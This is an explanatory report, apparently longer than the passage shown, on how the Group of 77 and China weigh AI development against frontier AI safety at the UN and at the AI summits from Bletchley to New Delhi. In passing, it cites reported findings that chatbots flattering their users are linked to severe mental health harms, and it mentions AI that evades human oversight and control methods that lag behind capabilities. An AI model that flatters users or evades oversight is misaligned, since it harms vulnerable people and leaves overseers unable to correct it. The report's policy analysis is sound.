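# The Group of 77 and China on safety and development in AI governance

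## The Group of 77 and the two views of what AI governance is for

The Group of 77 and China ("the Group") is the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations. It works mostly on economic questions, which now include AI. The Group sees AI mainly as a development issue, and it wants governments to set the rules at the UN, where every country has a seat. In wealthy countries, much of the debate is instead about the severe harm that the most capable AI systems might do. The Group speaks for about two-thirds of the UN's member states, so any worldwide agreement on AI depends heavily on what it wants and how far its members actually agree.

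### How the Group works

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 in Geneva on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development. The Group kept the name as it grew. It now says on its website that it has 134 member countries and aims to promote their "collective economic interests" and joint negotiating power.

That 134 includes China. On a 2022 version of its website, the Group of 77 broke the figure down as "133 countries Member States plus China". *China, always a member of the Global South* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that China has always supported the Group "though not a member". Joint texts are therefore issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". Below, "member" means one of the other countries, and China is counted separately.

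One country chairs the Group each calendar year, and the post rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Iraq held it for the first time in 2025 and handed it to Uruguay on 14 January 2026. The chair speaks for the Group. When a UN committee takes up an item, one delegation reads out a statement or introduces a draft resolution that the members have already negotiated. The Group works this way partly because small delegations cannot cover all the meetings that run at once, according to Global Policy Forum's *Characteristics of the UN General Assembly Second Committee*.

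How the members arrive at the common text is harder to see from outside. For *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue*, Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024) interviewed UN delegates and independent experts, and found that diplomats meet in person until they reach consensus. A state that wants a say has to send someone because it cannot submit written comments, and nobody keeps minutes for absent members to read. One member described the procedure to Novoselova and Baumann (2026) as "medieval".

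Many of these countries have only a handful of diplomats in New York, so a core of perhaps 10 to 30 states does the Group's work, according to The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024). Cuba and Pakistan have more influence in the Group than in world politics, and over a decade China has gone from silent observer to "big brother". Smaller members accept this because the others, though they may block some of their proposals, will back the rest. This arrangement leaves the Group's negotiators little freedom to compromise with outsiders.

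A joint statement is therefore good evidence of what no active member was willing to block, but weak evidence of what the hundred or so quieter countries care about. A missing topic is weaker evidence still, since the members may be indifferent to it or a single country may have objected. There is also a selection effect, because the Group coordinates mostly on matters before the General Assembly's economic and budget committees, as Baumann and colleagues point out, and so AI first reaches it as an economic question. Still, the unity is real. In an average year over the last decade, only about a tenth of the Group voted against its majority, according to The Global Observatory's figures.

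### Development first, or safety first

In *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador Lukman Al-Faily* (2026), Iraq's ambassador looked back on a year of negotiations, including those on AI, in which the Group had stressed "the centrality of development" and the need for adequate "means of implementation". "Means of implementation" is the UN's term for money, technology and training.

In the development framing, AI governance should first secure access, capacity, financing and a voice for developing countries. Its supporters emphasize the good that AI could do where doctors and flood warnings are scarce. They expect the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to develop, use and govern AI, to widen if nobody intervenes. Their main remedy is capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, institutions, computing power, data and money they lack. They can fairly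 call this a safety measure too, because a government cannot protect its citizens from an AI system if it has no one able to test it.

They also care about who writes the rules. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, China's foreign minister, Wang (2024), told a UN meeting that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony" and called for a governance mechanism within the UN in which all countries take part. China is a major AI power with its own interests in the matter, but a small state with no AI industry has at least as much reason to want a say.

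On the safety framing, AI governance should first prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. The concern is catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack planned with AI's help or AI systems that humans can no longer control. Supporters argue that governments can correct unfair access later but might have no way to reverse a catastrophe. The damage would also spread beyond the countries that built the systems, and a country with weak hospitals could fare worst in an engineered pandemic. Because only a few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, an agreement among those countries could achieve a lot without waiting for other governments.

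A government can hold both views at once. The conflict is over which problem should get budgets and diplomats' time first, and whether a small group may set rules before everyone is represented. Much depends on how likely and how near one thinks a catastrophe is. People who think it is remote see the safety framing as a rich country's worry or a pretext for keeping the technology from others, while people who think it is close find it strange to settle access first.

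### Three things called "safety"

The comparison is harder than it should be, because diplomats use the word "safety" for at least three different things.

In UN texts, "safe" usually appears as part of the formula "safe, secure and trustworthy". In resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly described such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, and "sustainable development oriented". The definition excludes military AI. A government can endorse all of these qualities without taking a position on frontier AI. Endorsing them doesn't mean choosing safety over development either, since the definition includes development.

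AI can also cause harm in everyday use, such as biased hiring, intrusive surveillance, fabricated video before an election and lost jobs. Resolution 78/265 lists many such risks, including discrimination, entrenched bias, damage to "information integrity" and arbitrary interference with privacy.

Resolution 78/265 and the Chinese-led resolution that followed it contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Neither mentions biological attack or loss of human control, and the closest reference is a passing one to "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The American representative spoke of "existential challenges" when she introduced resolution 78/265, according to the press summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. But the danger she is reported as describing next is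 AI-generated content that distorts political debate in an election year, which is a serious but everyday harm. How often a country's diplomats say "safety", or even "existential", therefore reveals very little about which framing they hold.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States and China each led an AI resolution through the General Assembly in 2024. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

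| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (the full title adds "for sustainable development") | *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* |
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Sponsors of the first draft | 55 | 28 |
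| Eventual support | More than 120 states besides the United States | 143 co-sponsors |
| Main requests | Help for developing countries; risk testing before use; safeguards for human rights and privacy | Financing, training and technology for developing countries; a UN report on their difficulties |

The first sponsors of the American and Chinese drafts look like two camps, with only four states on both lists: Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia. The American draft's first sponsors included many US allies and about twenty members of the Group, among them Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The Chinese draft's first sponsors, listed in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), were almost all members of the Group, including Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan.

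The camps did not last. More than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed the American text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, and Wang said the Chinese one had 143 co-sponsors. The UN has 193 member states, so at least seventy must have supported both.

The wording of the two resolutions overlaps just as much. In both, the Assembly's first decision is to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries. The Assembly also calls in both for financing and for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", and warns about AI without adequate safeguards. Resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), cites its American-led predecessor and reuses most of its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy",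 but omits the words on privacy.

The real difference is in the detail on controls. In resolution 78/265 the Assembly encouraged states to:

- test AI systems for risks before anyone uses them;
- let users and outsiders report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents;
- develop watermarks or labels for AI-generated content;
- look for bias in the data behind the systems.

It also called on them to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Resolution 78/311 has no comparable programme. It includes the aim of "minimizing" AI's risks, a request to act against algorithmic bias, and a statement that open-source AI brings risks as well as benefits. Most of the rest concerns practical help, including joint research laboratories and training centres. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties developing countries face.

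The American resolution, 78/265, and the Chinese one, 78/311, are both development resolutions, though the American text has a substantial section on everyday harms and the Chinese text only a thin one. The texts don't support calling the first the safety framing and the second the development framing. The speeches don't fit those labels either. When Wang presented a plan for capacity-building that September, he also promised that China would keep AI "always under human control" and offered to share its methods for testing and regulating AI.

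### What the UN has set up since

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact* as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments promised a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI, with full and equal representation of all countries, and help for developing countries in building, using and governing it. They were vaguer about funding, looking to the private sector and philanthropy in particular and asking the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". They also acknowledged that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", wording that could include catastrophic risk but doesn't mention it. Finally, they committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. IISD (2025) traces both ideas to an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up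 in 2023.

After negotiations in which the Group pressed its own demands, the Assembly established both on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Scientific Panel") has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Each year they summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Global Dialogue"), an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The Global Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to close digital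 divides. Its list of seven topics begins with safe, secure and trustworthy AI, followed by capacity gaps. Military AI is again excluded.

Neither body can order a government or a company to do anything. Each Global Dialogue ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may matter more because its co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas". Governments can use those consultations to argue about what should come first.

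### The question and the evidence

Three kinds of evidence help show whether developing countries actually put access, inclusion and capacity before the severe risks of frontier AI. The first is the Group's joint statements, which have many countries behind them in UN negotiations but show only what the members active in the room could agree on. The second is the AI summits, held by invitation since 2023, and the resulting agreements, which show what individual governments were willing to sign. However, signing may commit a government to little, and a missing signature reveals nothing about the views of a country that was not invited. The third is what members say separately, in their own speeches and when asked to rank their priorities. This comes closest to a national view, although it favours governments with enough staff to have written one down.

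## What the Group's joint statements say about development, risk and the United Nations

Twelve joint statements from January 2025 to autumn 2026 set out the Group's position on AI. The Group made most of them while governments were setting up the Scientific Panel and preparing the first Global Dialogue. Eleven have nearly identical titles, so the date is the only good way to tell them apart. The Group makes nearly the same requests each time, for skills, money, technology and a say in the rules. The risks it names are mostly inequality and everyday harms. None of the twelve statements mentions AI-assisted biological attack or loss of human control over AI systems.

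### Eight months of talks in 2025

The earliest joint statement, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), dates from 17 January, at the start of the talks on what became resolution 79/325. The Group spoke mainly about the lack of connectivity, infrastructure and skills. It wanted the Panel to inform governments so that they could "take advantage of the opportunities of AI". The only danger it raised was a wider digital divide.

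On 19 February the Group proposed subjects for the Panel to study. It listed five opportunities, two governance topics and one item on risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems". That item is broad enough to cover frontier AI, and the Group said the list was open to additions. It also wanted annual reports on AI's capabilities, risks and policy gaps. The Group therefore accepted risk as a subject for the Panel, but said far less about it than about opportunities.

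The Group commented at length on who would control the Panel. It wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which governments oversee scientists' assessments of climate research. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a bureau, and groups of independent scientists would do the work under them. On 14 March the Group "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the experts. It also wanted both new bodies to keep their focus on sustainable development. A Panel confined to that subject would have had little reason to study loss of control over AI, but the February list suggests that the Group did not intend so strict a limit.

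The Group wanted the Dialogue to have one track where governments would discuss regulation and standards, and another where companies, academics and civil society would advise. It opposed moving the meeting to a different city each year because that makes it harder for poorer countries to attend.

The Group lost on several of these points. The Panel has no plenary of governments above its experts, and the Dialogue alternates between two cities. The Group had also wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, one draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance and the next for a negotiated declaration, but the final text has neither. The drafts alone do not show which governments objected, but the Group had asked for more than the final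 text provides.

When the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, the Group said that its flexibility in the talks did not extend to its "core priorities". It listed "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" first, then a role in nominating experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under intergovernmental control, but it listed nothing about preventing harm.

This is the clearest ranking in any of the joint statements, but it reflects the priorities of a negotiation. Delegations focus on what the other side might refuse, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI was already first among the Dialogue's topics. Iraq read out the statement as chair and thanked Kenya, which had represented the Group throughout the eight months of talks. Kenya was also among the first sponsors of the American-led resolution of 2024, so the emphasis on capacity-building can't be attributed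 to a negotiator from a rival camp.

At the Dialogue's formal launch on 25 September, the Group asked again for affordable financing and technology transfer. It mentioned risk only once, when it said that scientific advice would help developing countries "manage risks", among other things.

### What the Group wanted the Dialogue to discuss

Preparations for the Geneva meeting began on 13 January 2026. At the first consultation, the Group added that developing countries should be able to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities", a more ambitious aim than access to systems built by others. On 12 February it backed the Secretary-General's choice of experts for the Panel and regretted that the appointments had gone to a vote. It asked the Panel to assess AI's risks as well as its opportunities, and to give advice aimed at fair access.

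On 8 April the Group commented on the Dialogue's draft programme. It supported the proposed themes but found several subjects missing or too faint:

- financing, including a Global Fund on AI;
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, many of which come from developing countries;
- the effect on jobs;
- "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term for sanctions that states impose without UN authority;
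- a clearer link to the Sustainable Development Goals.

The Group also wanted time for the accountability of technology companies and for practical uses of AI in farming, schools and health care. It did not mention frontier AI, but this is little evidence that it was unconcerned about risk, because it was naming gaps in a programme that already had a theme on safe AI. It also asked for more time with the Panel's experts, which suggests that its governments were willing to hear about risk.

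The Group used stronger language on 8 May, when it spoke of "profound risks" and said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". In context, it was raising concerns about harms such as inequality and bias, not demanding binding rules on the most dangerous frontier models. Right after "profound risks", the Group contrasted AI as a tool for sustainable development with AI as "a driver of deeper inequality". "Systemic risks" comes in a passage on ethics, just after algorithmic bias, lack of transparency, and the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation. The Group then asked for safeguards against "discrimination, bias, exclusion and other potential harms". "Other potential harms" could cover almost anything, but the examples given are all everyday harms.

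Even so, the line about voluntary approaches matters for frontier AI, because the Group has accepted that companies' promises are not enough and that somebody must impose safeguards. Supporters of the safety framing need the same principle, so they would only have to persuade the Group that it applies to more than bias.

The 8 May session covered two of the Dialogue's four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, and the AI divide. The 13 May session covered the other two: safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The second session was the obvious place for the Group to state any joint position on catastrophic risk.

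The statement of 13 May contains no such position. Under "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the Group asked mainly for national rules that could work together without being identical. It said no single model fits all countries and warned against standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". It also raised human rights, jobs, company accountability, the concentration of AI in a few countries and firms, and environmental costs.

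It did call for "meaningful human oversight", especially where AI directly affects people's rights and well-being. This seems to refer more to a person checking an automated decision about a loan or a hospital bed than to engineers keeping control of a system more capable than they are. The Group also asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", which goes well beyond the "mutually agreed terms" in both 2024 resolutions.

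### Restrictions on technology

The sharpest conflict with the safety framing is in a passage of the 8 May statement that is not about safety. The Group objected there to "measures that restrict technology flows", which it said could widen the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". It wanted "non-discriminatory" access to computing power and to "foundational models", the large general-purpose models on which others build.

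The Group was probably referring to export controls on advanced chips and the sanctions it had raised in April, though it named no country or measure. China, the main target of American chip controls, has a clear interest in such wording, as does Cuba, which is under American sanctions and is influential in the Group.

Control over chips and models is one of the few ways governments can influence frontier AI. A government that feared biological misuse might want to keep a very capable model from most users, at home and abroad. To a country denied access, this can look just like a rival protecting its lead, and without the chips or the model, that country cannot check which explanation is true. The Group asked for restrictions to be examined, not abolished, which leaves room for controls with a convincing safety case, but it did not say what would make a case convincing.

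### The Scientific Panel's report and what the Group took from it

In Geneva in July 2026, the Group said that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical help, and better coordination among UN bodies. It said the meeting's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, money, technology and partners. In one short paragraph, the Group recognized the importance of safe AI and called human oversight and safeguards against bias "essential". It then added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support".

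Delegates also had the Scientific Panel's preliminary report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main findings, and *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), quotes its warning about catastrophic harm. The Group said that the report confirmed "many of the concerns" of developing countries, but it was selective about which concerns it named.

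| Finding in the preliminary report | Source | In the Group's July statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | Tanner and colleagues | Yes, as high concentration, without naming either country |
| The AI divide is about the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it | Tanner and colleagues | Yes, at length |
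| AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind | Tanner and colleagues | No |
| AI could "cause catastrophic harm", on its own or through malicious users | UNRIC | No |
| Chatbots that flatter their users have links to severe mental health harms | Tanner and colleagues | No |

The Group reasonably stressed the parts of the report that supported its case, and did not misrepresent it. But the omission creates a problem for the Group's own programme. If control methods lag behind capabilities, a country that gains access to powerful AI agents also gains systems that nobody can yet reliably control, and the capacity-building it needs would have to include testing them. The Group was also selective about concentration. In May it said that control over AI was "mainly" in the North, although China, on whose behalf it was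 also speaking, ranks second in the Panel's figures.

The Group's silence on control may not reflect indifference. The Panel published its report only shortly before the Dialogue, and a text that so many governments must accept is unlikely to take on a new and disputed subject at short notice, although the Group did include the findings on concentration. Agreement on a joint text can also hide dissatisfaction with it. At a meeting of the Group's senior officials in September 2025, Naeem (2026), in *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*, thanked Iraq for seeking consensus on a ministerial declaration and then stated a regret on behalf of the Maldives. Members can also add their own points. When the Panel's co-chairs briefed governments in June, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) endorsed the Group's statement before raising matters that earlier speakers had not covered.

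The Group's purpose matters even more. It exists to bargain for money and technology, so its statements will focus on those even if its members also worry about AI's risks. The Dialogue's mandate, which centres on the Sustainable Development Goals, also encourages this focus.

The joint statements are therefore strong evidence that the Group puts development first when it speaks jointly, but much weaker evidence that its members would reject action on catastrophic risk. The 13 May statement is the best evidence for the second claim, because it left out catastrophic risk while addressing the theme where the subject belonged. However, a single unwilling government could have kept it out.

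The Group named the same risks again in the autumn, warning in a statement on the UN's communications department that malicious use of AI could spread disinformation and undermine "information integrity".

### The argument for universal forums

Besides resources, the Group's most constant demand is that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Its May and July statements contain the elements of an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

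1. AI is changing economies and societies everywhere, including in countries that build none of it.
2. Those who have to live with the rules should have a say in them. The Group called it unacceptable to exclude "the majority of the world's population".
3. The countries that lead in AI will not write rules that suit everyone else if they are left to do it alone, and rules that most countries cannot apply will fail.
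4. Only the UN gives every state a seat.
5. The main rules should therefore come from the UN, with governments in charge.

It is hard to dispute that AI affects everyone, but this is a better reason to give every country a say than to make all the main rules in one central place. Countries could decide together at the UN how AI systems should behave when they cross borders, while the few states with frontier developers agreed among themselves on limits to training. Small missions also benefit less from a seat than large ones do, as the Group implied in April when it asked the organisers to avoid overlapping sessions.

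Critics of universal forums mostly object that they are slow and weak, and there is plenty of evidence for this so far. Governments needed eight months to agree on the terms of a panel and an annual meeting, enough time on the Panel's figures for AI agents' capacity to double once or twice. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts and officials, some of whom found the Geneva talks abstract. The United States sent only working-level representatives. If a catastrophe is a few years away, a forum moving at this pace might not have got beyond discussing definitions by then.

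The reply is that governments left out of a fast agreement among a few countries have less reason to enforce it, and AI companies could move to places where nobody does. allAfrica (2026) carries a UN report in which Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. He argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. But he conceded that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately ..." for the shift of power towards a few companies.

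The argument from legitimacy is strong where a rule needs nearly everyone's cooperation, as with reporting incidents or stopping criminals from using AI across borders, but weak where two governments and a few companies could act quickly on their own. The Group also weakens its case because it wanted the Dialogue to produce shared frameworks, yet it insists on national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning each government's freedom to choose its own policies. These aims are hard to combine, since a universal agreement that leaves governments that much freedom will probably require very little of them.

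### The Secretary-General's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which he wanted them to develop within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply the rules. He said AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

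This puts the safety framing in the kind of universal forum the Group has always wanted, so the Group's response should show which of its demands matter most to it. The support for poorer countries matches what the Group asked for in July, and Guterres has also proposed a capacity-building fund like the one the Group found missing from April's draft programme. Common baselines are harder to reconcile with the Group's view that no single model of governance suits every country. The timetable is also tight, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and the only Dialogue session scheduled within the year is in May 2027.

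The Group's earlier positions suggest that the terms of a framework will matter more to it than the principle behind the framework. A framework that came with money, training and testing equipment would meet demands the Group has made since 2025. But if access to advanced models depended on standards that the Group's members could not yet meet, the Group would have the same objection it raised in May.

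## Which AI summits and agreements developing countries joined

At the first AI summit, eleven members of the Group signed a text that covers AI-assisted biological attack and loss of human control, neither of which appears in the Group's joint statements. The summits are invitation-based meetings, held at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Catastrophic risk was the main subject of the first summit's text but was missing from the fourth's, which 41 members signed. The lists of signatories don't support the idea that developing countries pushed safety off the agenda when they joined.

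### Counting the signatures

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. Sixteen of the 28 countries are outside the Group: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea helped found the Group but left after joining the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, in 1996.

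The remaining twelve are China and eleven members of the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Those eleven make up 8.3% of the group's 133 members. New Zealand, which is not a member, signed up a year later.

The same method gives these figures for all four summits:

| Summit | Countries that signed | Members of the Group | Share of the 133 members | China |
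|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 11 | 8.3% | Signed |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 | 10 | 7.5% | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 16 | 12.0% | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 41 | 30.8% | Signed |

The Seoul list comes from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the Paris list from the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the New Delhi list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The table leaves out Mexico because it does not yet appear on the Group's official membership list, although the Group approved its return in 2023. Mexico signed at the last three summits, so including it would add one to each of those counts.

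Of the Group's members, 46 have signed at least one of the four texts and 87 have signed none. The 87 include Iraq, which chaired the Group in 2025, and Pakistan, one of its most influential members. Only eleven members signed at the first summit, but they included India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria and have close to half of the Group's population outside China. Singapore was the only small island developing country to sign any of the texts before the New Delhi summit, where Fiji, the Maldives, Mauritius and Seychelles signed.

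The low early numbers reflect the hosts' choices more than the members' interest, because the host decides whom to invite. Even an invited government may have no money to send a delegation or no official who knows the subject. Nigeria signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but is not on the New Delhi list, and Uruguay, the Group's chair for 2026, signed at Paris but not at New Delhi. It would be as unwise to infer that the members missing from Bletchley did not care about safety as to infer that Nigeria had stopped caring about access to AI by the time of New Delhi.

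### What the signatories agreed to

At Bletchley, governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about keeping AI under control and aligned with human intent. They made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies suited to them, support a research network on frontier AI safety, and act "as appropriate". On access, they welcomed policies that "could help" developing countries build capacity, without promising any.

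Six months later, ministers in Seoul went further, agreeing to work out shared thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards and to make their safety tests compatible, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The severe risks they described included AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the agreement voluntarily. In the UN consultations two years later, the Group's joint statement on safe AI mentioned neither danger, though all ten countries were members.

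The simplest explanation is that the Group is silent at least partly because of how it negotiates. These ten governments were evidently willing to accept language about catastrophic risk when someone else had drafted it and they did not have to bargain over it with more than a hundred others. Accepting that language does not mean they made the risk a priority. The hosts, Britain and South Korea, chose the subject, and agreeing to develop thresholds required nothing immediate of the signatories.

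The leaders' meeting at Seoul was much smaller. Ten countries and the European Union issued the text reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and Singapore was the only Group member among them.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds, although ministers had promised them nine months earlier. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments" made there. In the English version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), their first listed priority is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". Safety appears in the second priority as one of several adjectives, and later as the first of many questions for global reflection, ahead of sustainable development, innovation, human rights law and consumer protection. The only specific danger the signatories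 promised to keep addressing was the threat to information integrity.

The Paris text includes a concrete measure on access, a platform for "public interest" AI that nine founding countries launched to support shared data, computing power, auditing, training and finance. Five of the nine are members of the Group: Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The signatories also backed the UN's planned Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which the Group was then negotiating in New York.

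The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to discussing safety. It says that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and supports "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the rest of the declaration is about cheaper access, skills, scientific research and the spread of useful applications.

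The declaration contains surprisingly little on development, though. The signatories "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources, but commit no money to it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Unlike the Paris statement, the declaration does not mention the United Nations, which is the Group's preferred forum, the Sustainable Development Goals, or developing countries as a group. More of the Group's members signed it than any other summit text, but it leaves out most of what the Group asks for at the UN.

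One look at the endorsers shows how little a signature could have cost. Cuba, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all signed.

### Who moved the agenda

Ten of the eleven members that signed at Bletchley, all except Nigeria, signed again at New Delhi just over two years later. Brazil, India, Kenya and the rest were probably content with both the safety text and the development text, so their signatures don't show which goal they put first. The host set the subject each time. Britain chose frontier safety, France chose investment and the public interest, with India as co-chair, and India then held its own summit on AI's "impact".

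Wealthy countries also helped change the agenda. At New Delhi, 48 of the 90 signatories were neither members of the Group nor China. The United States changed its position more than any developing country did. It signed the safety texts of 2023 and 2024 under President Biden, then refused to sign at Paris three weeks after President Trump took office. Reuters reported that the US government gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

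Britain also refused, but for nearly opposite reasons. A spokesperson for the prime minister said it would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest", and the government added that the text did too little on national security and offered too little practical clarity on global governance. China and Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, were missing at Seoul, and neither seems to have publicly explained why.

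The United States returned to the summit process at New Delhi. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the declaration was expected on Friday but emerged late on Saturday, with both American and Chinese support. It is hard to know what happened in between, but a text with no UN role, no mention of risk and repeated assurances that everything is voluntary is roughly what one would expect if the drafters needed the Trump administration to sign it. The omission of catastrophic risk from the declaration is therefore poor evidence of what the 41 members wanted.

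Opinions differ on whether the change was for the better. Global Relay's *From AI safety to AI action* presented the Paris summit as part of a worldwide turn from worrying about regulation to investing in innovation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because powerful AI was arriving faster than governments were responding. Companies' promises changed in the same direction as governments'. At Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for unmanageable risk. At New Delhi, one of the two commitments by frontier and Indian companies was to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

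The best defence of the change is that it brought in more countries. A forum with 41 members of the Group is more representative than one with 11, and governments that attend for the training programmes may also take part in discussions of biosecurity. Jobs and energy use, which received little attention at the first summit, also matter to countries with no frontier developer.

Some of those hoping for better access were also disappointed. Fortune reported that many had wanted the New Delhi summit to help middle powers keep AI's benefits from concentrating in a few American and Chinese companies, and described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Between 2023 and 2026, supporters of the safety framing formally lost a work programme, while supporters of the development framing gained a declaration and a larger audience but no programme of comparable substance to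 replace it.

### Members that test AI systems

Assigning staff to test AI models is better evidence of a government's concerns than signing a declaration. By May 2024 Singapore had an AI safety institute, a public body that evaluates advanced models, according to the UK government's announcement of plans for an international network of such institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya and Singapore among its ten founding members. The others were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

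Singapore has been an active member of the network, and in 2025 it led a joint exercise in which participants tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. This work is hard to classify as only safety or only development. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Kiswahili is a safety problem for everyone, because a malicious user can switch languages, and it also leaves Kenyans with a worse product.

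India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025. Universities and research centres share its work, which emphasises Indian languages and conditions. That December, the international network of these institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change resembles the one at the summits, and again developing countries are very unlikely to have caused it, since eight of the network's ten founding members were from outside the Group.

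Only two of the group's 133 countries were founding members, but few governments anywhere have the engineers and the access to models that such testing requires.

### Smaller clubs and the demand for universal forums

The Group's members readily join smaller groupings, including rival ones set up by the two AI superpowers, even though the Group insists on working through the UN.

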